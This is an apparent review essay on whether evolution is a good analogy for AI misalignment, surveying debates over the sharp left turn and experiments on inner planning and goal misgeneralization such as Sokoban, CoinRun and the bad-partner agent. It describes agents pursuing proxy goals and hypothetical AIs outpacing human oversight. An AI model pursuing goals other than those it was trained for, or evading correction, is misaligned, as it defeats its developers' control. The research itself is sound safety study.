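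Yudkowsky and Soares used the evolution analogy in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, the analogy is meant to counter the intuition that selecting for friendly responses will produce friendly AI. Transformer's *Book Review* gives one of the book's examples, which is that someone who designed natural selection would neither have intended nor expected people to invent calorie-free sweeteners.

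*Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reply to the book, objects that the book offers no theory that data could refute. The book's comparisons include the peacock's tail and the human taste for ice cream, both of which would have been hard to predict. The objection is fair for those examples. A surprising outcome shows that a search can produce surprises, but not how often it does or whether AI training is a search of the same kind.

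### Whether fitness was ever the target

Kaj Sotala (2023), in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, denies that fitness was ever a goal humans could fail to meet. In his main example, a breeder who likes pale moths starts with 100 moths, which carry 120 copies of the pale version of a colour gene and 80 of the dark version. The breeder lets all the palest moths breed, along with three quarters of the intermediate ones and half of the darkest. If each chosen moth passes on 100 copies of the gene, the next generation receives 5,400 pale copies and 2,600 dark ones.

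The fitness of the pale version is therefore 5,400/120 = 45, and that of the dark version is 2,600/80 = 32.5. The difference measures how strongly the breeder favours pale moths. But the breeder was aiming at paleness, and any other trait the breeder preferred would also have ended up with the higher fitness. *Concepts of Fitness and Selection*, a paper on evolutionary theory, supports this reading. It compares four definitions of fitness, including inclusive fitness, and argues that each of them measures the intensity of selection.

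In nature, the traits that selection favours keep changing and can even reverse. Some bacteria make both a toxin and its antidote. While these bacteria are rare, the toxin kills their competitors. Once every survivor has the antidote, making the toxin wastes energy and selection removes it. The antidote is then useless and disappears too, after which making the toxin is an advantage again. Selection can even lower a population's average fitness. Bushes that evolve trunks can shade their neighbours and take over, but a population of only trees uses so much energy on trunks that it bears less fruit.

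Sotala therefore thinks we should ask about particular drives, and says that people still have the ones selection favoured, such as caring for their children and sexual jealousy. People have always limited their families, including by infanticide and neglect, so contraception did not break a link that had held until then. Foragers, for whom children are more of a burden, have smaller families than farmers, for whom children are an asset. On this view, an AI whose developers always select for the same thing should stay even closer to it than humans have stayed to what selection favoured in them.

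A commenter replied that reinforcement learning also rewards different things at different times. Early in training, a Go program may win with a trick that works only on weak opponents. The trick stops working once opponents learn to defend against it, but the criterion is still winning. Sotala answered that Go training pushes consistently towards won positions, while the bacteria face a reversal, as if a program that had learned to win were then rewarded for losing.

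The reversal looks less complete if we treat the trait as a rule for growing a long coat in the cold and a short one in the heat. Selection favours that rule in both climates, provided maintaining it doesn't reduce fitness too much. The moths are also a special case because the breeder chose the colour, and that choice determined their fitness. When soot darkened English trees, by contrast, dark moths spread because birds found them harder to see, so more of them survived.

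The dispute over the word "target" affects the analogy less than it first seems to, because an outer criterion does not have to be anyone's goal. It wasn't one in Ackley and Littman's simulated world. The analogy requires only that drives persist while their consequences change. In the discussion, Sotala accepted this weaker version but rejected the stronger inference that an AI's behaviour is likely to depart from its training beyond recognition. His evidence about family size weakens the example of contraception, since contraception may express an old trade-off between children and other things, but it does not weaken the example of sweeteners.

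### Counting humans and counting genes

Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, accepts fitness as the measure of success and argues that humans do extremely well by it. There are about 8 billion humans and at most a few hundred thousand chimpanzees, so we outnumber a typical great ape species by more than 10,000 to one. Cannell adds that if intelligence often led species to stop reproducing, we might have found the ruins of earlier species that died out this way. But we would also find no ruins if such intelligence hardly ever evolves.

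Critics replied that selection favours genes that increase their share of the gene pool, whatever happens to the total. A small model shows how much the share and the total can diverge. Suppose organisms copy themselves, and carriers of a gene always leave 10 per cent more offspring than non-carriers. The gene also harms everybody, so that when a share $p$ of the population carries it, a non-carrier leaves $1-0.3p$ surviving offspring on average.

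The gene spreads from 1 per cent of the population to half of it in about 48 generations. Once every organism carries it, each leaves only $1.1\times0.7=0.77$ offspring, so the population shrinks by 23 per cent per generation. The total number of copies of the gene then falls toward zero, even though its share of the population stays at 100 per cent. Cannell answered that selection also acts on larger groups, which favours defences against such genes. The critics thought this force was much weaker than selection within a species.

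People do badly by the gene-share standard. Byrnes observes that if they wanted fitness itself, they would bid their life savings for the chance to donate sperm. But they do very well by head count. An AI developer would want to know whether the result of a search is good by the developer's own criteria, and neither standard measures that. Evolution had no developer, so Ecoffet and colleagues had to invent one before they could argue that going beyond fitness was an improvement.

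### Who designs the learner

Even a clear divergence in humans bears on AI only if developers build AI by a similar process. Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, doubts that they will build artificial general intelligence (AGI) that way. In the analogy, people write an outer algorithm that finds an inner one. The outer algorithm is the "lead designer", so people cannot explain how the inner algorithm learns anything. The inner algorithm is a general intelligence without further help from the outer one. Byrnes expects real development to lack at least one of these features.

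He prefers to compare the human genome to the code that engineers write, a human life to a training run, and an adult to the trained system. Evolution then has no counterpart, except perhaps an automatic search over a few settings in the engineers' code.

His reason is that automated search suits algorithms that take little compute to run and are too complicated for people to write. Image classifiers fit because they run in a fraction of a second and have to capture a great many details about how things look. Learning algorithms may need weeks on a supercomputer and work by fairly simple principles, such as gradient descent, so they don't fit.

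Long lifetimes limit how much information the outer loop can gain through selection. As a rough estimate, keeping the best of 1,024 candidates supplies 10 bits. If every candidate needs a month to show what it can learn, ten years of search supplies 1,200 bits, even with all the candidates running in parallel, while the human genome holds up to several billion bits. The limit is much looser if lifetimes are short, or if the outer loop uses gradient descent, which can adjust every weight after each batch. RL² has both advantages, although its learners learn far less in a lifetime than a person does.

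Byrnes also expects a discovered learner to run slowly. A network that needs a memory store may have to simulate one with matrix multiplications, even though the chip it runs on has real memory. He thinks the slowdown could be several orders of magnitude. A commenter thought a well-chosen architecture would keep the slowdown far below tenfold for almost any algorithm people care about.

Another commenter complained that Byrnes had ignored Clune's AI-generating algorithms and the research on evolving learning rules. The commenter cited Google Research's search over loss functions, which had rediscovered temporal-difference learning, a standard method that updates each prediction using the next one. Byrnes answered that the search supplied at most 104 bits, filling one gap in what would be thousands of lines of human-written code. The researchers had also made sure that the options included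 known methods. Later searches have discovered complete reinforcement-learning rules, which weakens his claim that people always invent the learning algorithms.

Other commenters pointed to GPT-3, a 2020 language model that could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, using a learning procedure nobody had written. Byrnes did not count this as the right kind of procedure, because the model could not keep building on what it learned without further training. The disagreement is therefore partly about how well a learned procedure must learn before it matters.

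Byrnes was predicting what developers will do, so his argument is no reason to think an AI-GA would be safe if somebody built one. Clune's programme aims to have the outer loop do most of the design. Byrnes accepted that a few more outer-loop searches might conceivably be enough for AGI, though he doubted it, and he expected very difficult inner alignment problems on both routes.

### Learners that die with what they know

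Quintin Pope notes in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) that individual animals, the inner learners in evolution's nested search, lose nearly everything they have learned when they die. Selection then slightly changes the mix of genes, and the next generation starts again. Humans reduced this loss by passing some of their knowledge on through culture.

Pope estimates that culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than genes, without any sudden improvement in the brain. A brain that updates itself twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years, while evolution takes one step per generation. If only one part in 10,000 of what a generation learns enters culture, that is still 120,000 updates' worth. The brain had been a powerful learner all along, but what it learned was lost at death.

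The estimate assumes that cultural knowledge is never lost. If each generation forgot a tenth of the existing knowledge, culture would stop growing at 1.2 million updates' worth, where losses match gains. A lasting takeoff therefore requires knowledge to survive over many generations, in addition to fast learners and a way to pass knowledge on.

Pope argues that ordinary AI training doesn't discard a comparable amount of learning. Developers put most of their computing power into one large model, because splitting it among millions of small learners and then discarding them would be very inefficient. Even MAML, which has an inner and an outer loop, used only 10 to 40 times more computation in the inner loop than in the outer one, and later work got about the same performance after removing nearly all of the inner loop.

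Pope rejects the assumption that ordinary training has two levels, but he agrees with his opponents about a process that does. If learners start from scratch, take billions of steps for every outer step and are then deleted, he writes, the process "would necessarily experience a sharp left turn" once learners could build on their predecessors' progress. His objection to the evolution analogy therefore applies to single-loop training, but not to an AI-GA whose learners have separate lifetimes.

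### Pope's conditions applied to two kinds of training

Pope lists three things a developer would have to do to repeat the human jump for the same reasons. The table applies them to the training of one large network and to an AI-GA that starts every learner from scratch.

| Pope's condition | One large network | AI-GA with separate lifetimes |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberately create an inner optimizer whose loss function leaves out human values | No. Any inner search arises unplanned | Yes, if the outer loop selects learning signals only by a task score |
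| Give it about a billion times more optimization power than the outer loop | No. One loop does nearly all the work | Depends on the length of a lifetime |
| Let it run without supervision from the outer loop | No. The training loss corrects the weights at every step | Yes, until the lifetime ends |

Existing two-loop systems fall far short of the human figure of a billion. Singh and colleagues' hungry and thirsty agents, for example, lived for 75,000 steps. If one part in 10,000 of their learning survived, each lifetime would pass on only 7.5 steps' worth, compared with 75,000 if all of it survived. The possible jump grows with both the length of a lifetime and the share of learning passed on, so a billion is not a minimum.

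Whether learners are deleted matters as much as the ratio. POET copies agents to new courses with their trained weights, so their learning already accumulates, leaving little room for a sudden gain. Singh and colleagues instead started each agent from scratch. In an AI-GA that did this with very capable learners, a sudden gain could come from something as simple as a shared file that one generation writes and the next reads. Designers might add such a file deliberately, or learners might find an unintended place to leave information.

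### Replies to Pope

In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* (2023), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that all three conditions are too strict. In his view, an inner optimizer works the same way whether or not anybody created it deliberately. It needs to be better than the outer process at the relevant tasks, not a billion times more powerful. Supervision can also fail even if it continues throughout. For example, selection has always acted on human culture, including by limiting the size of celibate religious movements, but it hasn't made people pursue fitness.

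Pope replied in a comment that his conditions describe a repeat of the human jump by the same mechanism, and that he had never claimed they cover every way an AI could go wrong. He had also named two other routes to rapid progress, in which AIs contribute to AI research or seek new training data. Mowshowitz considers both very similar to people teaching each other through culture. Pope expects them to produce smaller jumps, because neither would suddenly release an optimizer several orders of magnitude faster than anything before it.

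They also disagree about whether the human case is evidence at all. Let $G$ be the hypothesis that powerful searches generally lead to sudden jumps, and let $J$ be the fact that humans had one. Then

$$\frac{P(G\mid J)}{P(\neg G\mid J)}=\frac{P(J\mid G)}{P(J\mid\neg G)}\cdot\frac{P(G)}{P(\neg G)}$$

Pope reads Soares as thinking that humans would almost certainly not have jumped without such a general tendency, which puts $P(J\mid\neg G)$ close to 0 and makes the jump very strong evidence for $G$. Pope puts the probability close to 1, because he thinks the loss of learning at death already explains the jump, so the jump is almost no evidence for $G$. Someone who thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Pope's explanation is sufficient would use 1/2. If $G$ makes a jump certain, the odds of $G$ would then double, and a prior of 20 per cent would rise to 33 per cent.

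Jan Kulveit challenges Pope's confidence in the explanation. As *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* summarises the point, we don't know which innovation made the difference, so we can't be sure that AI development lacks an equivalent. Kulveit argues that animals already had ways of passing on what they learned, such as teaching and imitation. About a tenth of the neurons in two regions of the monkey brain respond both when the monkey acts and when it watches the same action. If there was so much to gain from passing on more, evolution apparently underused a channel that was already available.

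Kulveit suggests that culture may instead have been a new search, in which ideas varied, spread and competed across many brains and outlived them. A chance discovery could have started it without a large increase in how much children learned from their parents. A commenter countered that without symbolic language, the older channels could carry little general knowledge. But language may also have been a sudden discovery, which would support Kulveit's case.

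Kulveit also doubts that AI systems discard so little of what they learn. GPT-4 did not retain what a user explained to it from one conversation to the next, whereas a person would have remembered. Each conversation resembles a short lifetime whose learning is then deleted, even though a single loop trained the model. Pope's argument about training does not rule out gains from keeping this lost learning, though their size is unknown.

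### Divergent values need their own argument

A sudden gain in capability and a divergence in values can occur separately. Learners whose reward exactly matched the outer criterion could start sharing what they learn and improve very quickly without changing their goal. Kanagawa and Doya's overactive foragers had a faulty reward but no jump in ability.

Pope therefore gives a separate argument about values, against the common description of modern humans as a system that evolution trained in one environment and then released into another. Nobody alive today learned in the ancestral environment. Each brain starts fresh and learns throughout its life, so ancient and modern people are products of different training runs. A difference between two runs on different data does not show that one trained system changes its behaviour when it meets something new.

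This is right about the mechanism, and it separates the two gaps. A young forager that grows up among sweeteners and learns to eat them has learned exactly what its signal rewards. Human evolution is therefore good evidence for the criterion–signal gap, but much weaker evidence for the signal–agent gap, which is the closer parallel to what can go wrong in single-loop training.

Pope again grants the point for processes with two levels, calling the near-total mismatch between human values and fitness "an easily predicted consequence" of that structure. An AI-GA that evolves its learners' rewards would have the same structure. Mowshowitz doubts that the argument is reassuring even for ordinary training. If values depend so heavily on each run's data and conditions, and developers keep changing both, the next system's values are hard to predict.

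Byrnes tries to save the useful part of the analogy by replacing evolution with a fictional designer called Ev. Ev writes the human learning algorithm and the innate drives herself. She wants people to have high fitness, so she makes injuries painful and sugar pleasant. She tests her design in the Africa of 100,000 years ago, then leaves people alone until 2025, when she returns to find ice cream, open-world video games and drugs that alter the drives she installed.

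The story has no outer search, so Pope's objection about two levels doesn't apply, but Ev is still surprised. Byrnes attributes the surprises to a loop in which people generate ideas, select the better ones and build on them. Every round creates options that didn't exist when Ev ran her tests. The same loop makes people more capable, so the two halves of the sharp left turn might arrive together. An AI that could run this loop by itself would keep changing its own situation, so tests run beforehand could cover only some of the choices it would later face.

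This story depends heavily on Ev's long absence. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* uses the word "slack" for the room an inner process has before the outer one corrects it. Evolution left an enormous amount of slack, while developers can inspect a system, retrain it or switch it off within days. Byrnes considers this an important difference but doubts that people will keep up with systems that work out new things for themselves. More optimistic writers, as he summarises them, think that preferences are easier to teach than skills. For example, most people firmly oppose making a super-plague even though they have no idea how to make one.

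Given enough time, the outer loop might also correct the goals. Carlsmith imagines freezing technology at its present level and letting selection act for far longer on humans, who now understand evolution. This might produce people who value the spread of their genes for its own sake, people who simply want as many children as possible, or people with other long-term aims who maximise their fitness only to gain power for those aims later. All three types would have many descendants, so selection would not easily separate them.

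Carlsmith warns that the comparison between evolution and AI has many flaws, including that natural selection shapes human values only indirectly, through genomes and the brains they build. This flaw largely disappears for an AI-GA that searches over learning rules or reward functions, because its influence on the learner's values is just as indirect.

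## Experiments on inner search and misdirected goals since 2019

Researchers can train the same neural network many times, change its environments, and read or overwrite the numbers inside it while it acts. They can't experiment this way on human evolution, which happened only once and can't be rerun with different drives to compare the results. Since 2019 they have used these methods to study two separate questions: whether trained networks contain search or learning that nobody programmed, and whether agents pursue the wrong goal even when they were trained with the right reward.

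### A network that seems to plan

The best-studied example of inner search is a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on a small grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one push into a corner can make a level unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained the network with ordinary reinforcement learning on 900,000 levels, without giving it a simulator of the game or a search procedure. The network's memory has the same layout as the grid, and the network runs several rounds of computation before each move.

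After a billion training steps, the best version solved 99 per cent of new levels. Rival networks with built-in planning solved at most 84 per cent. When the number of boxes rose from four to seven, performance fell by only 3.5 per cent.

The network's success on medium-difficulty levels also rose by about 5 per cent when Guez and colleagues forced it to stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. A simpler recurrent network did not improve with waiting. Fixed habits would not obviously work better after a delay, so the first network was probably still computing something useful while it waited. But Guez and colleagues deliberately defined planning by behaviour, and a complicated enough set of habits might produce the same behaviour.

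### Reading and rewriting the plan

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the plan itself in a network of this kind. They used probes, which are simple models that learn to read one piece of information from a network's activations. For each square of the grid, one probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. It gave a score to each of five answers (up, down, left, right and never):

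$$\ell_k=w_k\cdot g$$

Here $g$ is the list of 32 numbers that one layer of the network holds for the square, and $w_k$ is the list of 32 weights the probe learned for answer $k$. The probe predicts the answer with the highest score. Another probe predicted the agent's own path in the same way.

A probe with 160 weights is too small to compute a route by itself. Probes that received the picture of the board instead of the activations did much worse, so the network must have done most of the computation. The predicted moves usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. These routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the network sometimes abandoned an obvious route that turned out to be blocked.

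A probe can also find information that a network does not use. To rule this out, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally took the short one. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations along the short route, and its weights for the appropriate direction to the activations at the start of the long route. As a control, they repeated this with random weights of similar size. The table shows how often the agent solved the level by the long route after interventions in the network's third layer.

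| Route that the intervention changed | Probe's weights | Random weights |
|---|---:|---:|
| The agent's own route | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| The route of a box | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random result for the agent's own route varied widely between sets of weights, so 27.8 per cent is only a rough baseline. The result for boxes is more reliable.

Bush and colleagues also saved a copy of the network every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. The better the probes could read plans from a copy, the more additional levels that copy solved when given extra computing time. Even a rough plan seems to have helped, so the reachability problem may be mild in Sokoban.

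In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) tried a more precise intervention at ordinary moments in hard levels, and it made the agent push a box in the direction they had chosen 49.3 per cent of the time. The success rate was 82.5 per cent when they required only that the intervention work for at least one of the three alternative directions without obviously trapping the box. The intervention tended to fail when the push would trap a box, and once it stopped, the network usually returned to a better plan.

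The same paper explains why the agent often walked in a circle before it touched any box, which looked like a fault because every step reduced its reward. The agent's plan improved faster during these loops than at other comparable moments. Forcing it to wait six steps at the start of a level removed about three quarters of the early loops. When the researchers retrained the network with an option to stand still at a smaller penalty than walking, it replaced many of the loops with waiting. The agent was apparently circling to gain time to plan, but someone who saw only its movements might have concluded that it liked walking in circles.

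### Whether the Sokoban network has an objective

To count as a mesa-optimizer, the network would also have to select its plans using an objective it represents. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found nothing in the network that represented the value of a plan. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not generate several plans and choose the best.

A year later, some of the same researchers worked out much of the mechanism. The network has 96 channels, each of which holds one number per square. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that 59 of these channels store planned moves. Erasing what those channels had stored from earlier steps cut the network's success rate by 57.6 per cent, while erasing the other 37 cut it by 10.5 per cent. The difference is not just a matter of numbers, because erasing a random 37 of the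 59 still cut the success rate by 41.3 per cent. The plan develops roughly as follows:

1. The network marks possible moves next to the boxes and targets.
2. It extends these paths over the following rounds of computation, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. It prefers straight lines and turns mainly when it cannot continue.
3. Walls produce negative values, which spread back along a blocked path and erase it, so that another path can take over.
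4. Where two directions compete for the same square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that this is an agentic mesa-optimizer, and so that such systems exist. They interpret the numbers along a path as a learned estimate of its value, and point out that this estimate differs from the training reward. The reward subtracts 0.1 for every step, so a route with four extra steps should be worth 0.4 less, but the numbers in the channels do not reflect length at all. The agent still tends to choose shorter routes, because the two ends of a short path meet sooner and the agent takes the path that connects first.

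If each end of a path grows by one square per round, a path of 8 squares connects after 4 rounds and one of 12 squares after 6. Delaying the shorter path by 3 rounds therefore lets the longer one connect first. Taufeeque and colleagues used this mechanism to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

This is a measured but harmless difference between a reward and what a network computes. It is less clear whether the difference is between two objectives. The network represents the targets and strengthens paths that reach them, but its preference for short paths comes from the timing of the process. A tool that read the objective from the activations would miss that preference. There is strong evidence that the network plans, but whether it has an explicit objective depends on how broadly we define the term.

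Sokoban is also a favourable case for finding planning, because the network's memory is shaped like the board, which makes plans easier to form and to read. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in another type of network and in a second game, but they did not settle whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

### Comparing learned learners with ideal ones

The Sokoban network plans, but its task is the same in every level. RL²-type networks have to discover their task within each lifetime, and for simple tasks we can compare them with an ideal learner, the Bayes-optimal agent. This agent knows how common each kind of task is, updates these probabilities correctly after every observation, and acts to get the highest total reward on average. The player that kept a tally on the two-armed bandit was an example.

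Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, trained recurrent networks on 14 families of tasks for which they could calculate the ideal solution. Ten families involved prediction and four were two-armed bandits, with lifetimes of 20 steps. The trained networks behaved almost exactly like ideal agents.

Mikulik and colleagues also compared the agents' computations, treating each agent's memory as a state that changes with every observation. They trained a small network to translate one agent's states into the other's, then checked whether the translated states led to the same outputs. Translating the trained agent's states into the ideal agent's worked well, but the reverse translation was sometimes inaccurate.

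Their explanation is that the trained network remembers more than it needs to. An ideal predictor of a biased coin is in the same state after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads, because only the total numbers of heads and tails matter. The trained network may have a different state for each order, in which case no single translation from the ideal predictor's state to the network's can be right for both.

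On the bandit tasks, even the untrained networks' states were easy to translate, probably because a large random network gives almost every history its own state. A good match between states is therefore weak evidence unless the outputs match too.

These results show that an outer loop can find a learning procedure close to the best possible, at least on small tasks where training converges. They reveal little about goals, because the networks always observed the same reward they were trained to maximize. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) provides slightly more evidence about goals. A Bayes-optimal agent is indifferent between a certain reward of 5 and an even chance of 0 or 10, since both average 5. Changes to the meta-training produced some learners that were sensitive to risk and others that acted differently in situations they knew little about. An outer loop can therefore shape a learner's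 attitudes to risk as well as its skill.

### Gradient descent inside a transformer

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, can also learn from examples in their context (the text or data they have received so far) without changing their weights. To find out how, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, trained small transformers to predict the next item in artificial sequences. In the simplest version, a hidden matrix turned each item into the next, with some noise. Every sequence had a new matrix, so a network could not store the answer in its weights.

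Their hypothesis was that the network builds its own model of the rule, $\Phi$, as it reads the sequence. It would do this by using gradient descent to reduce the total squared error on the items $s_1,\dots,s_t$ that it has seen so far:

$$L_t(\Phi)=\tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^{t-1}\lVert s_{i+1}-\Phi s_i\rVert^2$$

Suppose the items are single numbers and the sequence starts 1, 2, 4. With $\Phi=0$, the error is $\tfrac12(2^2+4^2)=10$ and the gradient is $-(1\times2+2\times4)=-10$. One step with a learning rate of 0.1 moves $\Phi$ to 1, which reduces the error to 2.5 and gives a prediction of 4 for the next item. A second step moves $\Phi$ to 1.5 and the prediction to 6, closer to the correct answer of 8.

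A simplified attention layer, the basic component of a transformer, can take the first of these steps. It multiplies the current item by each earlier item, uses each product to weight the item that followed that earlier one, and adds up the weighted items. In the example this gives $0.1\times(4\times1\times2+4\times2\times4)=4$, which equals the prediction after one gradient step.

After training, single layers of this kind carried out the step almost perfectly. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) had already reported the same result for layers trained directly on regression problems. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that one gradient step is the best a single such layer can do on regression data. Training therefore found the best procedure available to the layer, but from a very small range of possible procedures.

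Deeper networks also rescaled the data so that a step landed closer to the best fit. For simplified networks with several layers, a formula with 16 parameters per attention head reproduced the behavior of 3,200 trained parameters. The evidence for standard transformers is less direct. Probes showed that predictions improved from layer to layer, and errors fell with longer contexts almost exactly as the theory predicted.

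This optimization has an explicit objective, $L_t$, but it adjusts only $\Phi$. The items in the sum are fixed data, and nothing in the formula depends on what happens after the network makes its prediction. Suppose instead that predicting zero would turn the rest of the sequence into zeros, making it perfectly predictable. An agent that planned to keep its future errors low would predict zero. The regression would not, because it never compares the consequences of different predictions. The Sokoban network does choose moves by where they will take the boxes, which is why Taufeeque and colleagues describe their network, but not the regression, as agentic.

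Even a modest inner objective like this can be wrong for a new task. Von Oswald's group gave trained transformers lists of separate examples, each an input followed by its answer. A good learner would fit a model that links each input to its own answer. The transformers had learned from sequences to link every item to the next, so they also linked each answer to the unrelated input that followed it. With $n$ examples this adds $n-1$ false pairs, which made their predictions worse. Putting a learned separator between the examples improved the predictions considerably. In this case we can write down the inner objective and see exactly where it differs from what the user wants.

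### The coin at the end of the level

Few agents have an objective that we can write down, so most experiments on goals compare an agent's behaviour in training with its behaviour in a new setting. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) did this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin gives the only reward, worth 10. In training, it was always at the right end of the level.

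The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still handled the obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal, even though its training reward was correct.

The researchers also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some training levels. Doing this in just 2 per cent of levels made the agents miss the coin far less often, and a higher share helped more. The original levels already varied greatly in layout, which made the agents skilful but gave them no way to tell whether the coin or the end of the level mattered.

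Randomly placing the coin in 2 per cent of levels was enough to change what the agent learned. If an agent that always runs right misses half of the randomly placed coins, it loses an average of $0.02\times0.5\times10=0.1$ per level, or 1 per cent of its reward. A loss this small can still steer training if pursuing the coin has almost no downside. The energy-sensing forager, by contrast, incurred a penalty for its sensor.

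A maze game required more variation in training. The agent learned to go to the top right corner because the cheese it had to find was always there. When Langosco and colleagues trained new agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around that corner, the agents still used the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. The amount of variation needed therefore depends on the task and on how useful the proxy remains.

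Another game followed a suggestion by Matthew Barnett, whose key-seeking agent appeared earlier. The agent needed keys to open chests, and only opening chests brought reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth having. When later tested with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before it opened the last chest. Sometimes it tried to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed how many it was carrying.

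### Why the value estimate does not reveal the goal

The CoinRun agent had two outputs, an actor that chose its moves and a critic that estimated its future reward. The critic's estimates, which might seem to indicate the agent's goal, were highest near the wall at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them.

Langosco and colleagues then made the wall permeable. An agent that pursued the states the critic rated highly would have stopped at the wall or turned back. All 114 times it reached the wall, the agent walked through and kept going right, while the critic's value estimate fell. Training had given the actor and the critic different proxies, so anyone who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

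They also proposed a way to distinguish a wrong goal from a breakdown. It compares how well two explanations fit an agent's path: that the agent was trying to reach some goal, or that it was following a fixed rule without one. In a small grid world, the method gave a 99.99 per cent probability of being goal-directed to an agent that went to the goal's old position, and about 7 per cent to one that had memorised a single route and got lost when its starting point changed. The method requires a list of possible goals in advance, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds.

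None of this requires an inner search, and Langosco and colleagues state that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization. The failure can also be avoided. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper about the same game, reports that an agent learned to pursue the coin after further training on levels where the coin had been moved, even though it received no reward information on those levels.

### An agent that follows a bad guide

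*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes the same failure in an agent that, unlike the CoinRun agent, has to work out a new task in each episode. The agent must visit coloured spheres in a simulated world, in an order that changes every episode. It gains reward for visiting the correct next sphere, loses reward for visiting a wrong one, and receives its past reward as an input. In training, a partner showed it the correct order. The agent learned to follow the partner, and usually got the order right at the first attempt.

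Shah and colleagues replaced the partner with one that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it anyway and collected more and more negative reward, when doing nothing would usually have earned 0 or 1. To avoid this, it needed only to start exploring after the first penalty. When the researchers instead turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map, which showed incompetence rather than a misdirected goal.

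We could describe the agent's goal as following its partner, or as pursuing reward under a fixed assumption that partners are reliable. Even an ideal learner can keep following a bad partner, because its conclusions depend on the tasks it expects. Suppose one training partner in 1,000 is bad, and a visit to a sphere brings a penalty 1 per cent of the time with a good partner and 80 per cent of the time with a bad one. Three penalties in a row then raise the odds that the partner is bad from 1 to 999 to about 512 to 1, and an ideal learner would stop following. If training never includes a bad partner, the odds start at zero, and no number of penalties can raise them.

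Both explanations fit everything the agent did, and training with some bad partners would be a sensible remedy for either. But more evidence or better reasoning might help a mistaken agent recover if it could revise its assumption, while an agent whose goal is to follow would still have no reason to stop.

A language model can make a similar mistake while it learns from its prompt. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten examples of arithmetic problems with two unknown values each, in which the computer asked for those values before answering. When Gopher then had to add 6 and 2, it responded, "What's 6?" It had apparently learned to ask at least one question, although the prompt included an instruction to answer once all the values were known.

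### How the length of a lifetime shapes a goal

In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, the wrong goal came from training episodes that were too short. The agent had to collect apples and avoid monsters, and it could pick up shields that destroyed monsters on contact. Monsters were almost always present during the first 25 steps, so an agent trained on 25-step episodes learned to value shields, although shields themselves never brought any reward. In 200-step episodes, it kept collecting shields after it had destroyed the monsters, and gathered fewer apples as a result. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included time after the monsters were gone, behaved correctly.

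A designer who shortens learners' lifetimes to save computing power could remove the situations that separate a goal from its proxy, even though the outer loop would still score the learners by the right criterion.

Further learning can correct such an error, but it may come too late. In a third experiment, the agent never stopped learning and earned reward by chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more were left. While the agent was still unskilled, chopping faster always earned more reward. Once it became skilled, it cleared almost all the trees and earned almost no reward for a long time, until it learned to leave enough standing. When Shah and colleagues changed the rules so that trees could not grow back once all were gone, the agent still cut them all down, and further learning could not bring them back.

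### Measuring what a learned learner pursues

A test of both questions together would identify the objective that a learner produced by an outer loop pursues within its lifetime, and compare it with the outer criterion. Such tests appear to be rare, if any exist. Research on meta-learning usually measures how much reward a learner obtains. For example, *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a simulated walker in 10,000 environments and then measures how well it adapts to new environments and new rewards. This shows whether the learner can pursue a given reward, but not what it would pursue if the reward and a proxy favored different behavior.

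Existing experiments each supply some of the parts.

| Experiment | Learns within a lifetime | Evidence from inside the network | Separates the objective from a proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taufeeque and colleagues, Sokoban | No | Yes | Only for route length |
| Mikulik and colleagues, prediction and bandits | Yes | Yes | No |
| von Oswald and colleagues, sequences | Yes | Yes | Yes, but only for prediction |
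| Langosco and colleagues, CoinRun | No | Critic only | Yes |
| Shah and colleagues, bad partner | Yes | No | Yes |

A small test could use the two-armed bandit. In training, a lamp would light whenever an arm paid out, and the network would receive both the lamp and the payout as inputs. In the test, one arm would pay without lighting the lamp, and the other would light the lamp without paying. A network that learned to pull the lamp arm would score badly on the outer criterion. The researchers would also have to check that it could still find a paying arm when there was no lamp, because a network that had stopped working could also score badly.

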